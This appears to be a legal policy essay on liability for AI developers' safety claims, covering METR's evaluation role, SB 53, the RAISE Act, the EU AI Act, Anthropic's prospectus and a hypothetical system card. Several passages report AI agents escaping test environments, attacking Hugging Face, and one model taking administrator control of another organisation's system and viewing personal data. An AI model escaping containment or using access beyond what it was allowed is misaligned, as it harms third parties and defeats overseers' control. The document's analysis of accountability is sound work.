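| Assessment of faster AI research, November 5 | METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions | Any non-public information |
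| Reports under the terms announced on October 15 | No veto | Information in set categories |

Anthropic's heavy redactions to the November assessment show how much this power can matter. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew what kinds of information were missing. In a separate review published the same day, METR could also publicly dispute whether Anthropic had already crossed its warning threshold.

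Cotra argues that publishing evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators too, and makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. Redactions on this scale largely remove that benefit. Narrower redaction categories should help, but how much depends on how Anthropic applies them.

### How the arrangement compares with an audit

Embedded staff may see evidence that a financial auditor would recognise as useful. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in 2025, the public version contained much of the evidence Anthropic cited, including test results and information about safeguards. For the November 2026 assessment, Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

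A company can refuse an auditor's requests too, but the auditor can then withhold the approval the company needs to sell securities to the public. METR could publicise a refusal, which might embarrass the company, but it couldn't stop a model's release. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Companies pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest that METR avoids by relying on donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Developers do give METR tokens, the units in which they usually charge for use, and access to their models. METR needs that access for much of its work, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

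Gyges also doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with close enough ties to a client would have to step aside, even without proof that the ties had affected the audit. METR's ties don't show that it has softened a finding, and its criticisms of Anthropic's reports suggest that it is willing to disagree.

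METR controls its own methods and conclusions, which protects it from pressure by Anthropic but also means a court would have no agreed standard for deciding whether METR had tested enough. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Two capable teams with employee-like access could still disagree about how hard to push a model before concluding that it can't do something.

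If a system card turned out to be false, METR, unlike an auditor under Section 11, would not have to prove that it had investigated reasonably. A customer might sue for negligent misrepresentation, as Hanberry did over the magazine's seal, but would have to prove that METR had been careless. For now, METR mainly risks its reputation and the donations that depend on it.

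## Legal liability that AI safety claims already carry

AI developers face more legal risk over their safety claims than outside evaluators such as METR, which face little. California has banned false statements about catastrophic AI risk since January 2026, and several states are suing OpenAI under older laws against misleading the public. In November, Anthropic sold shares under the Securities Act of 1933, which made it strictly liable for any material falsehood about safety in its prospectus.

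### What California's SB 53 forbids

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in a system card. It doesn't have to hire an evaluator and can comply by disclosing that it used none.

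The same section bans frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban could also apply to a blog post, an interview or a prospectus, because it isn't limited to system cards.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would also have to contribute in a particular way, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The ban would cover the virology scores and the judgement about novel weapons in Anthropic's September system card.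 It probably wouldn't cover the 94.67% figure for harmless replies, because that figure includes ordinary harms such as illegal drug use.

SB 53's ban also has an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but unreasonable belief isn't enough. The exception is close to the due diligence defence, but Section 11 denies that defence to the issuer, while SB 53 gives its exception to the developer itself. Section 11 also makes defendants prove that they investigated. The SB 53 section doesn't mention investigation or specify who has the burden of proof.

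An error in one of Anthropic's reports shows how the exception might work. In February, Anthropic wrote that none of the employees it surveyed believed Claude Opus 4.6 met its threshold for automating research, although one had never directly answered the question. The attorney general would first have to show that the error was material, which is doubtful because METR reached the same conclusion about the risk from other evidence. Anthropic could then argue that whoever wrote the sentence believed it, but would have more trouble showing that the sentence was reasonable, because it had all 16 replies.

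When the same report rated the risk from biological weapons as very low, the company didn't know that its filters were off on contractors' platforms. Nothing suggests bad faith, so a court would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have checked every platform first. Under strict liability, the court wouldn't need to decide that.

Anthropic said in August that AI had sped up its research "not yet by a factor of 2", but it was less sure in the private version of its report. When developers publish documents to comply with California's law, they can redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. For those documents, at least, the attorney general could later compare the two versions, as METR did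 with Anthropic's report.

Only the attorney general can sue for the SB 53 penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. Customers and injured people can't sue under SB 53 over a false statement. The law protects certain employees who report violations, which may help the attorney general find errors that an outsider would miss.

### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

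Newsom had vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both that bill and SB 53. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own frameworks. The legislature dropped the audit, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exception for honest and reasonable statements.

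The reduction in the maximum penalty may matter most. In the earlier invented example, a developer with a due diligence defence pays for a $0.5 million check only if a false claim could cost it more than $5 million. The original maximum would have been high enough to make the developer check, but the final one is too low. Real costs will differ, and a court might count several false statements in one system card as separate violations.

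A $1 million penalty is trivial for the largest developers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.956 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the penalty.

Dropping the audit made errors less likely to be discovered. Honest developers also lost the chance to use a favourable audit to show that their statements were reasonable. The exception, like a due diligence defence, still gives careful developers less reason to leave claims out.

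### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The law firm Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) describes New York's rules as a "two-sided disclosure regime". Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Officials can compare the two accounts, so a developer takes a greater risk if it reassures the public while telling officials something more worrying.

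The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, but they mostly concern what a developer tells regulators. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for documents and information, and can fine the provider for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

| Law | Statements covered | Fault | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management, and large developers' statements about following their frameworks | No liability if the statement was honest and reasonable | $1 million per violation |
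| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Information that a model provider gives the Commission on request | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but those duties are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

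A fine in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026. Rijo puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at about $33.2 billion, which would already allow a fine of about $1 billion. That amount would pay for a lot of checking. But a developer would not face this kind of fine for a false figure in a public system card unless it also gave the figure to the Commission.

### Texas and a hospital software company's error rate

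States can also use general laws against deceiving consumers. Texas did so against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, before any state had a law about AI safety claims. Pieces sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is something the AI made up.

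The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure and others like it were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and, in September 2024, agreed to a settlement with no fine. For five years, if the company advertises such a figure, it has to explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to confirm it. It must also warn customers about known or reasonably knowable ways its products could cause harm.

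A rate that low is very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, Pieces would need about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe errors. Reviewers would also have to recognise every severe error, which depends on how "severe" is defined. Requiring the company to publish its definition and method therefore addresses much of the problem, even though Texas never established the true error rate.

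The terms also give the company a choice, and a rule for system cards could offer developers the same one. A developer could either publish enough detail for others to judge its figure, or keep the details secret and pay an outsider to vouch for the figure.

### Eight states and a federal inquiry

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that the attorneys general accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

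These allegations concern harm to individual users, so they fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. They also show that safety claims are easiest to take to court when someone can identify a victim, as a parent can when describing what happened to a child who used a chatbot. Nobody can identify a victim of an inaccurate score on a virology test.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is also looking at Anthropic. In October it demanded material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Such a demand is compulsory but isn't an accusation. If the FTC found a safety claim deceptive, it wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, but for a first offence it can usually obtain only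 an order to stop, not a fine.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, and announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit concerns an incident in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

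Bonta argues that OpenAI had misled its customers and the public about how safely it tests its models:

| What OpenAI told the public, according to Bonta | What Bonta alleges was true |
|---|---|
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately omitted or removed safeguards while experimenting with models and training them |
| It monitored its models robustly and kept constant oversight of tests | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
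| It tested models in environments secure enough to contain them | The environment was flawed, and OpenAI has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

No court has yet tested these allegations. Bonta reports that OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court.

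Most of the disputed statements describe what the company did, and an evaluator could already check claims of that kind. The evaluator could use logs to see whether anyone was watching the agents, and network settings to see whether the test environment had a route to the internet. A vague phrase such as "appropriate safeguards" is harder to prove false, because OpenAI could argue about what was appropriate. Bonta also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, and those policies would give a court something more definite to compare with the public statements.

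On the front of the complaint, Bonta cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the state's Civil Code that lets officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. He doesn't cite SB 53 there, but it could still play a part in the case because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

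Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, but the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require proof of that. The state has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public, not that anyone relied on it or lost money. The law also has no exception like SB 53's for an honest and reasonable mistake, so California has long had something close to strict liability for misleading safety claims. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove. When California cities and counties sued lead paint makers, an appeal court required evidence that the companies had known about the danger when they promoted the paint for use inside homes.

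The Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's $1 million, but courts can find many violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related false advertising law. The trial judge had charged $1,250 per violation and counted items such as individual brochures separately. If a court counted every reader of a web page about AI safety, the total could be far higher than anything SB 53 allows. A developer can't know in advance how a judge will count violations, so it can't easily work out how much checking is worthwhile.

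### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Section 11 applies directly to Anthropic's share offering. The company filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. The SEC declared it effective on November 18, and Anthropic (2026) announced the same day an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. Trading began the next day. By the time the offering closed, the underwriters had exercised an option to buy another 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers paid about $93.5 billion for the 1.127 billion shares.

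The first page of the prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, "a structure consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Its directors must weigh profit against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The same page carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged the accuracy of the prospectus, so investors can't treat the SEC's involvement as a check on the safety claims.

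The risk factors section of Anthropic's prospectus, which describes what could go wrong, runs to about 94 pages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also describes specific failures. Almazora reports that four models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting from 10 to 34 hours. An error during a test with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model version found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data.

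Anthropic had not previously disclosed these failures. It told investors that it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight. It had also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training. A company preparing to sell shares would normally prefer not to publish such an account, so this disclosure is some evidence that securities law leads companies to disclose bad news. However, Anthropic had disclosed embarrassing facts in system cards and risk reports without facing Section 11 liability.

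Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling its models as an ordinary business matter. He writes that it is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He says Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, such as METR's team, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. An investor would struggle to turn a complaint about emphasis into a Section 11 claim without identifying a material fact that the filing omitted.

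### How the wording changed in 15 days

The three versions of the prospectus show how a safety claim was revised, which is unusual to see. Zinner compared their wording about the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

On October 26, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. The addition disclosed that the problem had already occurred, which matters in court. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned of possible security problems without disclosing one it had already found.

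In the November 2 version, Anthropic also added a warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By November 10, the company had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It also removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Fear of liability may have prompted these changes, but there are other explanations. SEC staff often ask companies to revise their registration statements. Anthropic's research was also moving quickly, and the company had been collecting evidence on the acceleration throughout. METR published its own assessment of the acceleration on November 5, between the two amendments.

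Still, investors learned of the determination first. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its safety policy page. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated the day before, Anthropic had called its assessment of that model "uncertain" and promised to publish more soon about the overall trend.

The prospectus is more up to date but not very precise. Anthropic doesn't state which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic didn't allow it to publish them. An investor who doubted the determination would have little to check it against.

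Investors may also react to the determination differently from readers who care about safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Faster progress is therefore both a danger and a selling point. An investor who overpaid because Anthropic exaggerated its progress could sue, but one who bought after an exaggerated warning would probably have paid too little and so have no loss.

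### Whether the system cards are part of the prospectus

A false sentence in one of Anthropic's system cards doesn't by itself create a Section 11 claim, because Section 11 covers only the registration statement. Companies can sometimes make other documents part of a registration statement by referring to them, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. But the form Anthropic used allows this only for companies that have already filed an annual report with the SEC. A company selling shares to the public for the first time can't do it, so the system cards aren't incorporated.

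Liability for the prospectus covers its statements about testing, even if Anthropic took them from a system card. It can also cover omissions, so if the prospectus's description of the company's safeguards was misleading because it left out a bad test result, disclosing that result in a system card wouldn't necessarily protect Anthropic.

The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company calls a "voluntary framework" and can therefore rewrite. But if the prospectus falsely said that Anthropic had followed the policy, the company could be liable to investors under Section 11 and, if the statement concerned catastrophic risk, to California under SB 53. An honest and reasonable mistake would excuse Anthropic under SB 53 but not under Section 11.

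Now that Anthropic is listed on a stock exchange, investors who trade its shares can also bring an ordinary fraud suit over any public statement that affects the price, including one in a future system card. They would have to prove scienter, so an innocent copying error wouldn't be enough, but a figure that a manager knew was wrong could lead to a very large claim.

### Who could sue, and for how much

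Anyone who bought one of the 1.127 billion registered shares, including on the exchange, could sue Anthropic under Section 11. Buyers in the private placement, Anthropic's separate, simultaneous sale of unregistered shares, could not. Once both kinds of shares are trading, investors will find it harder to prove that theirs are registered. Section 11 gives no claim to customers or to people harmed by a model.

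The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Section 11 measures damages from no more than the offering price of $83, so investors have no loss to claim under it unless the price falls below that. If news of a false safety statement pushed the price down to $63, an investor who had paid $83 could claim $20 a share. An investor who had paid $111.50 could also claim only $20, despite having lost $48.50. Claims of $20 on every registered share would total about $22.5 billion, before any reduction for other causes of the fall.

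That is more than 22,000 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The comparison exaggerates the practical difference, because most errors in a system card would barely affect the share price, so investors would have no damages to claim. Section 11 would punish a false statement about a disaster that ruined the company much more heavily than a misreported test result that misled every safety researcher who read it.

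Anthropic's directors are liable too, unless they can establish the due diligence defence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, will choose most of them. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are meant to have expertise in fields including AI safety and national security. Liability gives the directors they choose a personal reason to question safety statements they don't understand.

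The underwriters can use the same defence. Rijo counted 22 of them, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. They could rely on an auditor for Anthropic's audited accounts, but the statements about thresholds and escaped models are ordinary parts of the prospectus unless another expert agreed to certify them. The banks therefore needed to make a reasonable investigation of those statements. If investors sue, a court may have to decide for the first time what such an investigation involves for an AI safety claim.

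METR's work would probably be part of that argument. Thirteen days before the registration statement took effect, METR had publicly questioned Anthropic's August account of the acceleration. A careful bank would have asked to see the evidence behind the new wording, just as WorldCom's banks might have asked why its line costs were so low. METR took on no Section 11 liability by publishing a critical report.

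### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX, the rocket company that has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, sold shares to the public in June. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the offering totaled $85.7 billion, including shares that the underwriters bought later. Section 11 therefore applied to anything SpaceX's prospectus stated about xAI's models five months before it applied to Anthropic's prospectus. According to the BBC, though, Anthropic was the first company devoted entirely to AI to offer its shares publicly.

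The difference affects which safety statements are material. Almost all of Anthropic's value depends on its models, so a serious falsehood about them would probably matter to its investors. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so the same falsehood about xAI's chatbot, Grok, might have little effect on the company's total value. A large enough scandal could still matter. In early 2026, regulators in several countries opened investigations after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children.

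Investors in the two companies may also have different access to the courts. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law appears to prohibit mandatory arbitration of these claims. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rule doesn't protect its shareholders.

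## Section 11 applied to a sample system card

No law yet applies Section 11's rules to system cards. Suppose a legislature copied them, simply replacing the registration statement with the system card. A developer then releases a model called Heron with a card of only four sentences, all of which turn out to be wrong:

| Class of claim | What the card states | What comes out later |
|---|---|---|
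| Measurement | "Heron declined 970 of the 1,000 harmful requests in our test." | The test logs show 907 |
| Record of process | "An outside evaluator tested Heron for ten working days before release." | The evaluator lost access after four days |
| Judgement | "We believe Heron can't significantly help a beginner make a biological weapon." | University researchers show that it can |
| Prediction | "We expect Heron's filters to block fewer than 1% of legitimate security questions over the next six months." | They block 5% |

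### The refusal figure and the ten days of testing

The figure of 970 is a false statement of fact, because an employee swapped two digits. Heron failed to decline 9.3% of the harmful requests, not 3%. A business choosing between models would probably care that the failure rate was about three times as high, which makes the error material. The developer is liable even though nobody meant to deceive. The executives who signed the card have a defence if they investigated reasonably, but they will struggle to prove it if nobody compared the card with the logs.

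The ten-day figure is also a statement of fact, but whether the error is material depends on what the evaluator didn't get to test. If it had finished its planned tests in four days, the other six may not matter. If it had saved its hardest attacks for the second week, readers will have wrongly assumed that someone tried them.

The evaluator probably wouldn't be liable for this sentence, even though it knew it had lost access. Experts are liable only for what they agreed to certify, and the developer wrote this sentence. A legislature could change that by requiring evaluators to approve every sentence about their own work.

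### *Omnicare* and the sentence about biological weapons

The sentence about biological weapons begins with "We believe", and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) sets out when a company is liable under Section 11 for an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing home residents, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks. According to SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions*, Johnson & Johnson allegedly paid Omnicare to persuade doctors to prescribe Johnson & Johnson drugs to nursing home patients. Omnicare settled with government agencies for almost $200 million without admitting or denying guilt.

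Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares sued under Section 11. They argued that the company was strictly liable because its belief was wrong, and they expressly did not accuse it of lying.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. In its example, a chief executive states that the company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor launched one with a higher resolution a month earlier. That is an untrue statement of fact. But if the executive says "I believe our televisions have the highest resolution on the market" and does believe it, the statement is true, because it only describes a belief.

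Heron's developer is therefore not liable merely because the university researchers proved it wrong. The Court left three ways to sue over an opinion.

The card may misstate what the company believed. This would be true if, for example, the chief executive approved the sentence after telling colleagues that Heron would obviously help a beginner.

An opinion can also contain a false fact. Suppose the sentence continued "because 40 beginners who used Heron did no better than 40 who didn't", when each group had only 14 people. The developer would be strictly liable for the false numbers, even if it made the mistake innocently and sincerely held the opinion.

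Finally, an opinion can mislead by hiding how little inquiry supports it. The Court's example was a company that states its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. Readers of Heron's card would expect people who understand biology to have tested the model. The developer could be liable if no such person had tested it, or if the card omitted its evaluator's warning that Heron was dangerous.

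This last route is narrow. As the law firm White & Case explains, an investor has to identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge, and a court will consider any hedges and disclaimers in the document. Leaving out some contrary evidence isn't enough. The Court's example was a junior lawyer who doubted a practice that six more senior colleagues had approved. Similarly, a developer could probably omit one biologist's dissent, but not a warning from most of its biologists.

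*Omnicare* gives developers a good reason to describe their methods. If the card discloses that three biologists tested Heron for two days, nobody can claim that it hid how brief the testing was. *Omnicare* also gives developers a reason to add "we believe" to every claim, though those words wouldn't protect the developer from liability for the refusal figure, because a reader would expect a belief about 970 refusals to rest on a count, and the developer counted 907.

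### The forecast about the filters

Congress left initial public offerings out of the 1995 safe harbour for forecasts, but an older SEC rule still protects forecasts in those offerings. Under Rule 175, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a forecast in a filed document doesn't count as false unless the plaintiff shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis for it or didn't make it in good faith. The SEC wrote the rule mainly for financial projections and managers' plans, so a legislature would have to extend it to forecasts about a model's safeguards.

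The developer would have a reasonable basis for predicting that the filters would block less than 1% of questions if it had tested them on 20,000 earlier questions and they had blocked 0.6%, but not if someone had picked the number because it sounded good.

So a faithful copy of Section 11 would make the developer strictly liable for only two of Heron's four sentences. For the judgement and the prediction, liability would depend mostly on whether the developer was honest and had done some work. That test is close to SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements.

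### What a reasonable investigation of a test could involve

Every defendant except the developer would need to show that they had reasonably investigated any sentence that no expert had certified. SEC Rule 176 (*Circumstances affecting the determination of what constitutes reasonable investigation*, Code of Federal Regulations) lists what a court should consider, including the type of company, the defendant's position, how much information was available, and whether the defendant reasonably relied on employees whose job was to know the facts. A director with no technical training could therefore rely on the developer's head of testing more than an evaluator could.

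An evaluator could start checking the refusal figure by comparing the card with the logs, which takes a few minutes and would have caught the swapped digits. It could then confirm that the logs came from the version of Heron that went on sale, and rerun 100 randomly chosen requests. With a true failure rate of 9.3%, it should expect about nine failures, rather than the three implied by the card.

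Running the test again won't reveal a mistake in the grading. Suppose the logs did show 970 refusals, but the grading program counted any reply that began with an apology as a refusal. In 60 of the 970, Heron apologised and then helped. A second run would give much the same score, so a person would have to read some of the replies. A random sample of 50 from the 970 would include at least one of the 60 about 96% of the time.

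A court would find it harder to decide whether the evaluator should also have written harder requests. The evaluator probably didn't have to, because Heron's card describes only what happened in one test. If the card had stated that Heron "reliably declines harmful requests", an evaluator that certified the sentence would have needed to investigate much more widely.

The first ruling on these questions would probably make evaluations more thorough and more expensive. McLean's ruling in *BarChris* had that effect on share offerings. *Recent Developments under Securities Regulations in the United States*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, described lawyers, accountants and underwriters checking more intensively after the decision, and companies paying more to raise money as a result.

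### Who would play each part

The developer takes the issuer's place, and its chief executive or whoever has the authority to stop a release could sign the card. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) says Anthropic's prospectus shows who can pause a release and advises investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Personal liability for a false card would give the person with that authority another reason to insist on a delay.

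An evaluator is more like an expert than an underwriter, because its professional standing gives readers a reason to trust the figures. Like an underwriter, it investigates a company on behalf of outsiders, but it doesn't sell the model and can't stop its release. An underwriter sells the shares, and a company that can't find one will usually have to abandon a conventional offering.

If evaluators were treated as experts, the directors and officers would no longer have to investigate the refusal figure once an evaluator had certified it, unless they had reason to doubt it. Readers would gain a specialist's check but might lose several others, and a small evaluator might be unable to pay the damages if it got the figure wrong.

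Money is less of a problem for Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose in September to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will attack and test its models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it argues that the money should come from a shared pool or from governments. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool and helps other businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the success of the models it evaluates, as an underwriter has in the shares it sells. A legislature could reasonably ask more of Accenture than of METR, which relies on donations.

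Cloud companies fit the underwriter's role better in some ways. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models and can refuse to carry one. The law could treat them like sellers under Section 12 of the 1933 Act, who must refund the buyer unless they show that reasonable care would not have revealed the falsehood. A business that had paid a cloud company $40,000 to use Heron could ask for its money back. But it couldn't return a service it had already used, so a court would have to decide how much of the $40,000 had bought something of value.

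A cloud company can't block a release if the developer also sells the model on its own website. The cloud company would need the developer's records to check how the developer tested the model. Some cloud companies also own shares in the developers whose models they carry, and Google also competes with those developers.

An insurer has its own money at stake and can demand to see records before covering a developer, but it could prevent a release only if the law made insurance compulsory. It cares about false statements only if they make insurance claims more likely, so it might ignore an error in a chart but ask detailed questions about the filters. Some insurers would prefer not to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require the leading developers to have explicit cover for those risks if they want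 government contracts.

### Why the damages don't carry over

Section 11 damages start from what the buyer paid, and Heron's card is free. Applied literally, the formula gives every reader damages of zero.

The legislature could base damages on the price of the model instead. Someone who pays $20 a month for Heron might argue that it would have been worth only $18 if the card had given the correct refusal figure. The customer could then recover $2 a month, but that amount is unrelated to the harm that makes the figure important.

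Suppose a criminal uses Heron to write software that locks a hospital's records, and the hospital loses $3 million. The hospital has never used Heron or read its card. Even if Section 11 let it sue, it would have trouble showing that the card's wrong figure caused its loss. If the card had given the correct figure, some businesses might have chosen another model, but the criminal could still have used Heron. The hospital's real complaint is that the developer released a model with weak safeguards.

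Investors don't have this problem to the same extent, because a false prospectus can raise the price everyone pays, including people who never read it. A system card has no comparable effect on people who neither buy nor use the model.

A bank that connected Heron to its customers' accounts because of the refusal figure would have a better claim, since it relied on a particular sentence and lost money as a result. But a false card can put others at risk besides customers like the bank.

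### Penalties, damages and public enforcement

A legislature could impose fines on developers for false statements whether or not anyone had lost money. The fine would have to be large enough that checking a statement properly costs less than risking a false one, and it could vary with the developer's revenue and the seriousness of the error. If the fine were fixed, a developer would pay as much for the swapped digits in Heron's refusal figure as for concealing a warning about biological weapons.

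Damages based on harm would compensate the hospital, but usually through a lawsuit over the model, not the card. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US law already allows such suits if a developer's carelessness causes injury or property damage. The paper also describes several limits of these suits. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out that AI was involved. Damages can't exceed what the developer can pay, and courts handle harms such as election interference badly because these harms aren't concrete injuries.

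In these lawsuits, the system card becomes evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats didn't have one. The court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. Heron's developer might defend itself against a similar finding by using a detailed card to show that it had taken sensible precautions. But a plaintiff could use the same card to help prove that the developer knew about a weakness and did too little. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Developers may therefore have a reason to say less even if the law never penalises a false card.

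Public officials could demand Heron's test logs and order a correction before anyone was hurt. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over private lawsuits if they could have only one, but would rather have both. Regulators may fall behind the technology or come under the industry's influence, while lawsuits go to many courts, which can punish carelessness that no rule anticipated.

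Penalties enforced by a regulator fit the four sentences on Heron's card better than damages do. But the penalties would not compensate the hospital, which would still need a claim over the model itself.

### Protection for developers that pass an audit

Several proposals offer developers legal protection in return for outside checks. Kierans and colleagues base theirs on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the US nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. They suggest that a federal body certify AI developers' safety practices and documentation, with a similar limit on liability to encourage developers to volunteer. They think careful documentation would also reduce responsible developers' legal risk and make it easier for outsiders to check safety claims. They acknowledge that limiting liability doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

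Governments could also license private organisations to do the checking. In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments set safety goals and private regulators compete to find the best ways of meeting them. They thought governments lacked the speed and expertise to write detailed AI rules themselves. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the attorney general license such organisations and given the developers they certified a defence against some injury lawsuits.

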